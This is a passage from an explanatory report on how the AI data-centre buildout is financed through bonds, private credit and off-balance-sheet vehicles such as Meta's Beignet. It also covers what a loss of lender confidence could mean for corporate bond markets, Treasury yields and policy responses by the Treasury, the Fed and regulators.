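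| $5.3tn | Capital spending by large technology companies | 2025–2030 | Goldman Sachs |
| $5tn, with $4tn from debt | Data centres worldwide | To 2030 | Tunguz |
| $2.9tn, with more than half from outside investors | Computing capacity for hyperscalers | 2025–2028 | Morgan Stanley, in Van Nieuwerburgh |

Tunguz's $4 trillion figure is the most useful one to test because it is a forecast of debt. It comes to $800 billion a year over five years, or $1 trillion a year over the four years from 2027 to 2030. Companies sold about $1.36 trillion of US investment-grade bonds in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about $2.3 trillion a year. At that pace, each year's AI debt would equal 34% to 43% of annual bond sales.

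AI companies were already borrowing nearly as much as Tunguz forecasts. The Federal Reserve's wide measure of AI debt passed $680 billion by late November 2026, a pace of about $750 billion for the year. The forecast therefore requires investors to keep lending at roughly the 2026 pace, or up to a third faster, until the end of the decade.

Keeping that up may be harder than doing it once. AI borrowers have few old bonds to repay, so investors can't fund the new bonds with repayments from old ones and have to hold more debt each year. Tunguz calculates that $4 trillion would make the US corporate bond market 34% larger, which implies that the market is now worth about $11.8 trillion. If those bonds pay an average of 5.5%, their owners receive about $650 billion a year in interest. Reinvesting all of it in AI debt wouldn't cover $800 billion, and pension funds and insurers need some of it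 to pay their customers.

#### Will $4 trillion of the $5 trillion really be debt?

Tunguz bases his estimate of $4 trillion in debt on the 70% or more of their cost that data centre projects typically borrow, although $4 trillion is 80% of the $5 trillion total. He admits to having "a naive view of the bond market". More seriously, the 70% is typical of buildings and their power supply, which make up only about a third of the cost. Hyperscalers have mostly paid for the chips and other equipment themselves. Morgan Stanley expected debt to cover only 40% of the total, which would reduce Tunguz's $4 trillion to $2 trillion.

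But the share Morgan Stanley assigned to debt already looks too low. It allowed for about $200 billion of corporate bonds from 2025 to 2028. The five hyperscalers sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and about $210 billion of dollar-denominated bonds by early November 2026, passing the four-year figure in less than two years. Debt could well total between $2 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030.

#### What the hyperscalers can pay themselves

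Goldman's forecast allows a separate estimate for the largest companies. Subtracting about $400 billion for 2025 and $800 billion for 2026 from its $5.3 trillion leaves $4.1 trillion for 2027 to 2030. Their operating cash flow in 2026 is a little below their capital spending, so take it to be $750 billion. If it doesn't grow at all, the shortfall is

$4.1 trillion − 4 × $750 billion = $1.1 trillion

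If the companies' operating cash flow grows by 15% a year, they will bring in about $4.3 trillion over the four years and can pay for everything. Amazon's grew by 29% in the year to September, so 15% isn't an extravagant assumption.

But spending plans have also been growing. Goldman's own total was $4.5 trillion before companies reported their first-quarter results. If spending from 2027 were 25% higher than $4.1 trillion, the companies would be about $800 billion short even if their cash flow grew by 15% a year. They also need cash for dividends and investments in AI developers. The estimate leaves out smaller companies that build data centres, which have much less cash.

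The hyperscalers' funding gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to well over $1 trillion, depending mostly on whether their cash flow grows as fast as their planned spending.

### Private credit and off-balance-sheet vehicles

*Private credit* funds lend directly to companies and projects, usually with money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. Their loans don't trade on public markets, so lender and borrower can negotiate terms that would not suit an ordinary bond. Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply about $800 billion of the debt for AI computing by 2028, four times as much as it expected from corporate bonds.

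The investment firm Carlyle thinks private credit may have to supply about $1 trillion, according to 金融界. That is more than half of what the industry manages now. Even if all of it were new money, AI loans would make up at least a third of the enlarged industry, and more if funds already hold some. In a white paper, Carlyle called failing to set clear limits on such lending potentially the industry's biggest mistake. Mark Jenkins, who runs Carlyle's credit business, said it was hard for lenders to go "all in" when nobody knew how AI would make money or which companies would get the profits. Carlyle wants to keep lending to AI projects, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their risks.

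In August, six other firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, announced plans to mobilise over $500 billion (Lindholm, 2026, *Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR to mobilize over $500bn*). They want to make Nvidia computing systems an investment open to ordinary institutions. The $500 billion is a target, and the firms still have to persuade those institutions to provide much of the money.

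#### How Meta financed Hyperion

Much of this lending goes through *off-balance-sheet vehicles*, separate companies that borrow to build a data centre and then lease it to a hyperscaler. The best-known example is Meta's Hyperion campus, which has about two gigawatts of capacity and costs around $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh traces the deal from the lenders to the lease.

Meta sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%. Their joint venture, Beignet, sold $27 billion of bonds in October 2025 at a yield of 6.58%. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks* reports that Meta turned to PIMCO for a $26 billion data centre bond issue, which is probably an early account of the same deal. If so, PIMCO had a direct interest in this kind of debt when it argued that AI borrowing wasn't driving Treasury yields.

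Beignet uses the bondholders' money to build the campus. Meta will start paying rent in 2029, when it expects the campus to open, and Beignet will use the rent to pay the bondholders until the bonds mature in 2049.

The lease was the difficult part to negotiate. The bondholders wanted 20 years of reliable rent, while Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. They agreed on five leases of four years each, with a guarantee from Meta. If Meta decides not to renew, Beignet will put the property up for sale. If the property sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would pay the other $8 billion, and the bondholders could get their money back.

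Meta must therefore either pay more rent or risk having to pay under the guarantee. But US accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now, because neither is probable enough on its own. According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum".

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet's bonds yield at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own debt, which adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the deal. Meta pays this extra interest through its rent. In return, it avoids reporting $27 billion of extra debt, which helps protect its credit rating. It also continues to look like a software company with few physical assets, and shareholders usually value such companies more highly than builders of infrastructure.

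#### Does this bring in new money?

Vehicles attract some investors who wouldn't otherwise lend to a hyperscaler. For example, a property fund can own part of a building, and an insurer can lend with the building as collateral. But many of the lenders are the same insurers and pension funds that buy hyperscalers' ordinary bonds. If an insurer buys $500 million of Beignet's bonds instead of Meta's, Meta has moved the debt off its balance sheet without raising money from a new lender.

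Private credit funds also borrow from banks. If funds raise half their money that way, lending $1 trillion to AI projects requires about $500 billion from banks. BIS notes that banks also provide credit lines to the vehicles, so a bank can be exposed to a data centre even if it never lent to the hyperscaler. Van Nieuwerburgh said on the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question* (2026) that, by a preliminary count, investors had already lent about $1.4 trillion to such structures, with banks holding roughly half. The total is more than Morgan Stanley expected all AI data centre debt to reach by 2028, so it may include older or more loosely related loans.

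Estimates of the hyperscalers' hidden obligations also vary. Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion that didn't appear on balance sheets. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* cites a figure of $1.65 trillion from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Adding these obligations to the vehicles' debts would count some money twice, because Meta's future rent will repay Beignet's bonds.

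Moving debt into a vehicle does little to protect the Treasury market. Beignet's bonds run for 24 years at a fixed rate, so they expose investors to about as much interest-rate risk as similar Meta bonds would.

### Can an AI developer borrow on the same scale?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a public credit rating, so they have usually rented computing power from hyperscalers, which can borrow more cheaply. Epoch AI describes a way for the developers to rely less on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. In 2026, investors led by Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company called AI XPV Platform, which buys Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to repay the debt.

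The lenders accepted different amounts of risk. Broadcom, which profits when companies install more of these chips, guaranteed lenders against most losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The unguaranteed debt is also repaid last, so the 2.75-percentage-point difference overstates the value of the guarantee alone.

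Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic. The company Fluidstack will rent them, and Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, because investors committed nearly $50 billion to a building programme that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue.

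This is good evidence that investors were willing to lend against future AI revenue in the first half of 2026. It is weaker evidence about much larger sums, because Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the chip debt. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the same platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. The first deal covered a little over one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts could cost up to

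20 × $34.5 billion = $690 billion

and 87% of that is $600 billion. A guarantee is valuable only if the company behind it can pay. Broadcom would probably face claims just when demand for AI chips had collapsed and its own revenue was falling. Either lenders will have to accept more of the risk themselves, or many other strong companies will have to offer guarantees.

By October, reports from lenders had become less encouraging. In *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) wrote that lenders were growing noticeably more fearful and exasperated.

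### What lenders were charging by late 2026

The table compares the interest rates in these deals with those on three hyperscalers' own notes. The rates on the hyperscalers' notes come from Moltzen.

| Debt | When | Interest rate | What lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beignet bonds, due 2049 | October 2025 | 6.58% | Meta's rent and guarantee |
| Anthropic chips, guaranteed | By August 2026 | 5.75% | Anthropic's rent, the chips and Broadcom |
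| Anthropic chips, not guaranteed | By August 2026 | 8.5% | Anthropic's rent and the chips |
| Lake Mariner data centre | By August 2026 | 7.75% | Fluidstack's rent, the building and Google |
| Microsoft notes, due 2046 | Autumn 2026 | 6.15% | Microsoft |
| Meta notes, due 2046 | Autumn 2026 | 7.35% | Meta |
| Oracle notes, due 2046 | Autumn 2026 | 8.65% | Oracle |

Meta was paying more on its own notes in autumn 2026 than Beignet had paid a year earlier. If Beignet's bonds yielded at least one percentage point more than Meta's would have, Meta could have borrowed at about 5.6% or less in October 2025, and its borrowing cost had since risen by around 1.8 points. The 30-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.8 points between mid-November 2025 and mid-October 2026, so roughly one point of Meta's increase came from a wider credit spread. That is much more than the average widening of 0.3 points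 that TwentyFour Asset Management reported for hyperscalers in late summer.

Lenders also charged some companies much more than others. Oracle paid 2.5 percentage points more than Microsoft for debt of the same maturity, or an extra $250 million a year on every $10 billion borrowed.

Around the end of July, the price of five-year credit default swaps on Oracle reached a record 212 basis points, so insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default cost $212,000 a year. Axios linked the rise to cheap Chinese AI models, which could reduce what customers are willing to pay for computing power. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the price corresponds to a default probability of

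2.12% / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 3.5% a year

or about 16% over five years. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk. Banks that have reached their lending limits also buy these swaps, which raises the price without any new doubts about Oracle.

Lenders were charging more, especially to weaker borrowers, but they were still lending. Amazon and Alphabet had to offer larger concessions in the summer, but orders for their bonds still exceeded the amounts for sale, and the $50 billion week followed in the autumn. Moody's thought that most of the companies' finances remained very strong, even though their balance sheets were changing.

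### Why there is no fixed amount of money

Investors own about $32 trillion of Treasuries and nearly $12 trillion of US corporate bonds. Another $4 trillion of AI debt would equal about 9% of that total. There are enough savings to buy it, but most are in other investments, and their owners will move them only for a better return. At 6%, Meta might attract an insurer that would otherwise buy a utility's bond, and at 7.35% it may also attract investors who would normally buy shares or riskier debt.

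How much companies want to borrow depends on the price too, but perhaps not by much. Take a one-gigawatt campus that costs $41 billion. About two-thirds of this, or $27.3 billion, pays for computing equipment, which lasts perhaps six years. The other $13.7 billion pays for buildings and power, which might last 30. The yearly cost of wear and obsolescence is

$27.3 billion / 6 + $13.7 billion / 30 ≈ $5.0 billion

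If the owner borrows 80% of the $41 billion at 6%, interest adds about $2.0 billion a year. At 9% it adds about $3.0 billion, which raises the combined cost by 14%, from $7 billion to $8 billion. A company earning the 65% gross margin that SpaceX reports could easily afford that, but the project would become unprofitable if competition had already cut the margin to almost nothing. The high margins that optimists point to therefore also let borrowers pay higher interest rates, which makes investors willing to lend more.

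This agrees with Van Nieuwerburgh's view that the companies are too "gung-ho" for higher interest rates to deter much building, and with Bessent's description of their borrowing as almost "yield-agnostic".

Higher yields can't remove every limit on lending, though. An insurer that has reached its cap on Oracle debt can't buy more at any yield. Lenders may also refuse to raise the rate beyond a certain point because higher interest makes default more likely. On $10 billion of debt, going from 8% to 12% costs the borrower another $400 million a year, which could ruin a weak company. Such a company may be unable to borrow at all, even while Microsoft is still borrowing at 6.15%.

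Brill suggests that credit may set the pace of the AI revolution. If it does, it seems most likely that smaller developers and companies with a lot of debt would have to cancel projects first, while the strongest hyperscalers kept building at a higher cost.

### Would slower building help?

Waters expects that companies may have to slow down in 2027 even if investors are willing to fund them. Memory chips and power equipment are in short supply. In November, voters backed more than 40 local measures to pause permits for new data centres. Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many of them, also replaced Republican governors with Democrats. Most Wall Street analysts expect more political pressure to slow construction.

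A slowdown would reduce the need for outside money. In the earlier example, a company that got back this year's $100 million and wanted to invest $200 million next year needed $100 million from investors. If shortages limited its investment to $120 million, it would need only $20 million. Fewer new data centres would also keep computing power scarce, so the owners of existing ones could charge high prices for longer.

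But AI companies would then have to wait longer for the revenue from new data centres, and Waters points out that their high share prices depend on that revenue. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year, delaying all of a company's future profits by one year reduces their present value by about 9%. Higher prices for computing power in the meantime would offset some of this loss for companies that already own a lot of it, but would make things worse for a developer that has to rent it.

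The benefit to lenders depends on whether the delay comes before or after a company borrows. If a hyperscaler can't get a permit, it doesn't need to borrow for the project. At Lake Mariner, investors have already lent $3.2 billion at 7.75%, so interest costs about $248 million a year. Fluidstack, the tenant, starts paying rent on each building only when it is ready. If a transformer shortage delayed the whole project for a year, the developer would need another source of money to pay that interest, perhaps more borrowing.

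Shareholders' reaction would also affect how much money companies could raise. If shareholders welcomed the higher margins, Meta could sell more shares on good terms and borrow less. If they cared more about the lost growth and Meta's share price halved, the company would have to issue twice as many shares to raise another $95 billion.

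## What could go wrong in the bond market, and what can officials do?

An investor who buys Meta's notes due in 2046 may want to sell them long before then. That is easy on an ordinary day but could be much harder if many other owners wanted to sell at the same time.

### How dealers trade company bonds

Most company bonds trade through *dealers*, usually large banks, which buy from one investor and hold the bond until another wants it. Suppose a dealer buys $20 million of Meta bonds from a fund at 99.8% of face value and sells them to an insurer two days later at 100%. It earns $40,000. But if the bonds have a duration of 12 and their yield rises by 20 basis points in those two days, the dealer loses about $480,000.

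The dealer can short Treasuries to protect itself against a general rise in yields, but this doesn't protect it if the credit spread on Meta's debt widens. It also has to borrow money to pay for the bonds, and capital rules require it to hold some shareholders' equity against them. Dealers therefore try to own few bonds and sell them quickly.

BNY found from Federal Reserve data that dealers in the nearly $12 trillion company bond market were recently *net short* as a group, meaning they had sold more borrowed bonds than they owned. They may have run out of room on their balance sheets, or they may have stayed short on purpose because they expected companies to sell more debt.

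Dealers' short positions would help at first in a sell-off, because dealers would have to buy bonds to return the ones they borrowed. But the Fed's figure combines their positions in all companies' bonds. If dealers are short $5 billion of bank bonds and own $2 billion of Oracle's, they are net short $3 billion, but they may not want any more Oracle debt.

BNY also found that *fails*, trades in which the bonds aren't delivered on the agreed day, had increased in recent months. This could be an early sign that dealers are struggling to pass bonds from sellers to buyers, or clients may just be trading more. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell was still narrow, and BNY saw no immediate cause for alarm.

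If dealers won't buy the bonds, other investors have to. Among BNY's clients, insurers added $18 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 and investment managers added $12 billion, while foreign clients' holdings fell by about $1 billion. BNY mentions the $8 trillion in money-market funds as another possible source of demand. But these funds can hold only short-term debt, so their customers would have to withdraw the money and take more risk with it.

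Many likely buyers already own a lot of AI debt. The bank MUFG estimated that AI-related sectors made up 18% of the investment-grade index at the end of 2025, according to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down*.

The five hyperscalers had about $350 billion of debt outstanding in July 2026. Suppose bond funds want to sell 4% of it, or $14 billion, in one week, and dealers will take only $2 billion. Insurers that have reached their caps can't buy the rest, and pension funds may need weeks to decide. The price of the bonds has to fall until somebody else will buy them. Funds that need cash sooner to repay their customers may instead sell Treasuries or another company's bonds, which spreads the fall in prices to borrowers that have nothing to do with AI.

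### How a loss of confidence could spread

Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), described some possible triggers in a letter to two members of the European Parliament. Lagarde (2026) wrote that AI revenue could disappoint if a cheaper open-source model forces prices down or if companies can't get enough energy, chips or grid connections.

AI shares would probably fall first, and investors who had bought them with borrowed money would have to sell. For example, a hedge fund with $10 billion of its own money borrows $20 billion and buys $30 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, the fund owns $24 billion of shares and still owes $20 billion, so only $4 billion is its own. To reduce its debt to twice its own money again, it has to sell $12 billion of shares, half of what it has left, and use the proceeds to repay its lenders.

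Something like this happened in July 2026. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed when its leveraged AI bets went wrong, and that its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. Bond investors kept lending, though, and Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds the next month.

In a more serious fall, lenders would start to doubt the companies' profits and demand wider spreads. If the spread on a bond with a duration of 12 widens by one percentage point, its owner loses about 12%. According to Colliander, the ECB found that spreads on hyperscaler bonds had already widened compared with those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially at long maturities. The ECB thought this might mean that investors consider the ratings too generous. If rating agencies agreed and downgraded the companies,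 funds that are allowed to hold only highly rated debt would have to sell.

The hyperscalers could go for some time without selling bonds, because they have few to repay in 2027 and could cut construction. But they have also signed long-term contracts. The ECB estimates that technology giants had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026, far above the lease figures from Moody's and Nikkei. The ECB's total probably includes promises to buy chips and other equipment, which a company can't easily cancel when its shares fall.

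Smaller developers would get into trouble sooner. Suppose one built a data centre with a $2 billion short-term loan and planned to repay it by selling long-term bonds at 7.5%. Interest on the bonds would cost $150 million a year, and rent brings in $200 million after running costs. If investors now want 12%, interest would cost $240 million, more than the rent can cover. The lender would then have to extend the loan or take over the data centre and its ageing chips.

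#### Who would take the losses?

Private credit funds would take some of the first losses because they lend to these developers. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of loans, half financed by its investors and half by a bank. If the loans lose 20% of their value, the investors' share falls from $5 billion to $3 billion. The bank hasn't lost anything, but its $5 billion loan now equals 62.5% of the fund's assets instead of 50%. The bank may refuse to lend more or ask for some of its money back, and then the fund can't refinance other borrowers either.

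Insurers and pension funds would lose money on several kinds of investment, because they own hyperscaler bonds, stakes in private credit funds and shares. A fall in prices does not by itself force an insurer to sell a bond it planned to keep for 30 years. Downgrades are more of a problem, because insurers have to hold more capital against lower-rated debt.

The ECB tested part of this chain in May 2026 by simulating a severe global shock to private credit. According to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, direct losses at euro area institutions were limited, but falling prices of shares, high-yield bonds and *leveraged loans* (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) caused larger indirect losses, particularly for insurers and pension funds. The ECB concluded that private credit was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis on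 its own, according to Newsquawk's *ECB Financial Stability Review*.

Ara reported that euro area banks also had much less exposure to private credit than they once had to American subprime mortgages. But the ECB warned that this exposure could grow if private credit became an important source of funding for data centres. American lenders are more involved in the data centre boom, so the European results may understate what would happen in the US.

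### Would Treasury yields rise or fall?

Investors who sell AI shares and bonds have to put the money somewhere, and many would choose Treasuries. The economy would also weaken if companies stopped building data centres, and the Fed would probably cut its rate. If investors came to expect a rate two percentage points lower for three years, the average over ten years would fall by

(3 × 200) / 10 = 60 basis points

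The hyperscalers would also reduce the supply of duration by selling fewer long-term bonds. On 17 November, Treasury yields dropped to their lows for the day as large technology shares fell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Buys $1.18 Billion in Long-Term Bonds* (2026). This is the usual pattern, though a single afternoon is not much evidence.

In March 2020 Treasury yields rose even though shares were falling. When the pandemic began, companies and funds wanted cash, and Treasuries were the easiest thing to sell. The ten-year yield rose from about 0.5% to 1.2% between 9 and 18 March. Investors were selling more Treasuries than dealers could take, and the Fed had to buy over $1 trillion of them in about five weeks.

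Hedge funds could cause a similar rush after an AI crash. Suppose a fund owns $100 billion of Treasuries, bought with $2 billion of its own money and $98 billion of loans. It then loses $500 million on AI shares. If its lenders still require it to put up 2% of the value of its Treasuries, its remaining $1.5 billion can support only $75 billion of them. The fund has to sell the other $25 billion, even if the US government's finances haven't changed.

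France provided a recent example in October 2026, when its ten-year government yield rose above 5% for the first time since 2002. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes part of the rise to hedge funds reducing their borrowing. The effects on British and other government bonds were limited.

*High public debt, NBFIs and the risk of market dysfunction* (Zhu, 2026), a BIS bulletin, found that high government debt makes government bond markets more likely to stop working properly. A large role for non-bank financial institutions (NBFIs), such as hedge funds and insurers, also increases that risk, but it makes unusually good trading conditions more likely as well. This fits the hedge fund example, in which the fund makes Treasuries easier to trade while it can borrow and harder to trade when it can't.

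Investors may also have become less sure that Treasuries are safe. In November 2025 the ECB published a study of whether Treasuries' role as a safe haven had changed since the US tariff turmoil that April.

I think yields could jump for days or weeks but would most likely fall over several months, because a weaker economy and a lower Fed rate would outlast any rush for cash. The two-year yield would probably fall furthest, while the 30-year yield would still reflect worries about government debt. The Fed also has less freedom than in 2020, when inflation was low. In late 2026 it was raising rates, and expensive energy could make it slow to cut them.

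All this assumes that the trouble starts with AI. If inflation or deficits pushed yields up sharply, and the higher yields brought down AI shares, Treasury prices would fall along with the shares, and Treasuries would offer investors little protection.

### What the official warnings found

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the ECB and the Bank of England all warned about AI debt in the autumn of 2026. They differ on whether this debt is already making government borrowing more expensive.

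The IMF made the strongest claim, that huge loans for AI are pushing yields higher while government debt is rising sharply, according to finews.com's *IMF warns of dangerous mix of AI boom and debt crisis* (2026). The Bank of England says only that demand for capital from AI investment may be adding to global real interest rates. It found that yields in Britain rose mainly because investors expected higher policy rates. The term premium, which is the part of the yield that a larger supply of long-term bonds should raise most, mattered less.

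The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimates that this is about 8% of investment-grade company issuance, while BNY put the share at just over 12%. The Bank is probably counting bonds worldwide, since its numbers imply total issuance of about $3.8 trillion.

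Lagarde wrote that ECB analysis had found that hyperscaler bonds had no significant effect on euro area government yields and only small, temporary effects on the timing and price of similar company bonds. Euro area investors had also recently increased their holdings of government debt. This evidence is useful because hyperscalers were new to the euro market and sold very long bonds there. According to Colliander, they now make up almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run. But they had only about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, much less than in dollars, so the effect in the US could be larger. Lagarde expects AI borrowing to grow substantially and calls its future effect on yields uncertain.

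On 18 November the ECB published its twice-yearly stability review together with an analysis of AI debt, Puga's *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026). The review compares the rapid move towards debt with both the dotcom boom and the US mortgage boom of the 2000s, but does not call AI a bubble. One of the ECB's concerns is that the debt outlasts the useful life of much of what it pays for, especially advanced chips.

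The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) expresses much less concern about banks. In it, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes that euro area banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI assets, although they could suffer through their links with other institutions. Only 2.2% of their loans were in trouble in September, a record low. Funds and other non-bank investors are more exposed because US technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of their shareholdings. If those shares fell by 30%, these investors would lose about 5% to 8% of their share portfolios. A loss of that size would be dangerous mainly for funds that had borrowed or whose customers wanted their money back quickly.

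The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system, said earlier in the autumn that linked shocks had become more likely. It named AI, private credit and borrowed money among the risks, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). In its November report, the Bank worried that AI financing had become so complex and circular that stress in one market could spread more easily to another. But it found that such effects had been limited so far and that the British financial system had held up.

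### What the Treasury did

The US Treasury can lower long-term yields by leaving investors with fewer long-term bonds. It can buy some back, or sell fewer and borrow for shorter periods instead.

It tried buybacks first. Until August it bought at most $2 billion of bonds with 10 to 20 or 20 to 30 years left in each operation. After the yield peak it announced at least $4 billion, and the U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026) set a maximum of $6 billion for 10 September. Seven of these long-term buybacks took place by 4 November. At $6 billion each, they would have removed at most $42 billion of bonds, or about 0.13% of GDP. Vayanos and Vila's largest estimate for central bank purchases was a fall of about 40 basis points for purchases of 12% of GDP, which implies

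0.13 / 12 × 40 ≈ 0.4 basis points

The 30-year yield fell by as much as 9 basis points on the day of the announcement, so investors were probably responding to the sign that the Treasury wanted lower yields. BNY also thinks the signal mattered more than the size of the buybacks. The drop didn't last, and the 30-year yield reached a new high in October. April LaRusse of Insight Investment called the buybacks too small to make much difference and said that if the Treasury is unhappy with yields, it should change what it sells, according to 金融界's *美财政部将公布季度再融资声明，花旗预计其11月起削减20年期和30年期美债发行规模* (2026).

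By mid-November, investors were less eager to sell. On 17 November they offered the Treasury only $4.5 billion of long-term bonds, compared with at least $10.5 billion at each of the previous seven buybacks. EconoTimes reports that the Treasury bought $1.18 billion. A buyback can't remove many bonds if their owners want to keep them or ask too high a price.

#### The November refunding

Every three months the Treasury publishes its plans for bond sales in a *refunding* statement. In August it said it would consider future "changes" to the size of its auctions, where it had previously written "increases" (Newsquawk, 2026). Traders began to expect the Treasury to sell fewer 20-year and 30-year bonds, and Citigroup predicted cuts as early as November.

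The Treasury made no cuts on 4 November. It offered $125 billion of securities, including $42 billion of ten-year notes and $25 billion of 30-year bonds. About $97 billion was to replace maturing debt and about $28 billion was new borrowing, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Hunter McMaster* (2026).

But the Treasury did change its wording again, dropping "at least" from its promise to keep auction sizes steady for at least the next several quarters. Analysts often take "several quarters" to mean two, so changes could come in the first half of 2027, according to 央广网's *为削减长债标售铺路？美国财政部关键措辞“生变”！* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio. Wells Fargo and TD Securities expected cuts to 20-year and 30-year auctions in August 2027. JPMorgan expected the Treasury to leave those auctions unchanged and sell more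 short-term notes, so that long-term bonds would gradually become a smaller share of its debt.

The Treasury could make a fairly small cut, selling $5 billion less of 30-year bonds each month and borrowing with short-term bills instead. After a year, investors would hold $60 billion less of these bonds, or about $114 billion in ten-year equivalents. That could offset around 60% of the duration that hyperscalers' bonds added in the first nine months of 2026. By the same reasoning as for buybacks, though, it would lower yields by less than one basis point, because the AI bonds probably didn't raise them much.

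But the government would have to refinance more often. It already auctions more than $500 billion of bills a week, 金融界 reports, which leaves it exposed if markets suddenly become unsettled. If short-term rates rose by one percentage point, the $60 billion of bills would soon cost an extra $600 million a year, while the interest on 30-year bonds would have stayed fixed.

Investors may also trust the Treasury less if it changes its plans whenever yields rise. This is why Ashok Bhatia of the asset manager Neuberger Berman welcomed the November decision. Many had feared that officials would artificially hold down long-term yields. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of dealers and investors that advises the Treasury, thought that larger auctions, mostly of two- to ten-year debt, might be needed in the second half of the 2027 fiscal year. Its *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*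 attributed the autumn's higher yields to a stronger economy and its "associated financing needs", energy shortages and the Fed's first rate rise.

### What the Fed and bank regulators could do

The Fed can buy Treasuries in almost any amount because it creates the money to pay for them. This makes it the strongest defence against a sell-off like the one in March 2020. The Fed is much less suited to lowering yields in ordinary times. If it raises its policy rate to slow inflation while buying long-term bonds to make borrowing cheaper, the two actions work against each other.

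The Fed may even be moving in the opposite direction from the Treasury. Newsquawk reported in August that the main dealers expect the Fed's portfolio to shift over the long run towards bills and other Treasuries with much shorter duration. If the Fed buys more bills, the Treasury can sell more of them without finding private buyers. But private investors would then have to hold long-term bonds that the Fed used to hold, unless the Treasury sold fewer long-term bonds.

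The Fed could support company bonds directly, as it did in 2020. It set up one facility to buy new bonds from companies and another to buy existing ones. Nobody used the first, and the second bought only $14 billion, yet BNY notes that many people credit the announcement with narrowing credit spreads. Investors were willing to buy bonds again once they knew the Fed would buy them.

BNY thinks that Warsh's Fed would need an extremely strong reason to do this again. It might treat a fall in hyperscaler bond prices as a local problem, or even as a useful lesson for investors who had come to rely on rescues. Lenders who expect no rescue should charge more for risk before a crisis, but they also have more reason to sell quickly once one begins.

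#### Easing the limits on banks

Regulators can make it cheaper for banks to hold bonds. Suppose a rule requires capital equal to 5% of the value of every asset, however safe. A dealer that holds $1 billion of Treasuries then needs $50 million of its shareholders' money. If shareholders want 10% a year, the dealer has to earn $5 million a year on the Treasuries. With a 4% requirement it would have to earn only $4 million, so it would agree to more trades.

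A looser rule allows dealers to hold more bonds, but in a panic they may still prefer not to, and with less capital they would be less able to absorb losses. British regulators face the same choice. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the committee planned to lower some minimum requirements while keeping a 13% benchmark for major banks. It also reports that the committee warned that energy, government debt and AI financing could all cause trouble at once.

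The committee also kept a separate 2% buffer, which it can reduce in a crisis. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, reducing the buffer would free up to £2 billion of capital to absorb losses or support new lending. Regulators can do this only if they built up the buffer in good times.

### What does a 10-basis-point rise cost?

The Treasury expected to borrow $618 billion from private investors in the last quarter of 2026 and $800 billion in the first quarter of 2027, after repaying old debt, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing, $10 Billion Below August Estimate* (2026). If all of this borrowing cost 10 basis points more, the extra interest would be

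$1.418 trillion × 0.1% ≈ $1.4 billion a year

This is small for a government that borrowed $2 trillion in 11 months, but the cost grows as the government replaces old debt at the higher rate. CBO's estimate of $379 billion over a decade averages about $38 billion a year. A rise limited to long-term yields would cost less, because much of the government's borrowing is in short-term bills and notes.

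On a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage, the monthly payment is about $2,661 at an interest rate of 7% and about $2,688 at 7.1%. The difference is $27 a month, or a little over $320 a year. Only people who have a variable rate or who take out a new mortgage, including to move or refinance, would pay the extra amount.

If mortgage rates rose 85 basis points to 7%, matching the ten-year Treasury yield's rise in 2026, this household would pay about $224 a month more than if it had borrowed in January. If the hyperscalers' bonds accounted for 2 to 6 of those basis points, the range in the rough estimate based on CBO's rule, they would add about $5 to $16 to the monthly payment.
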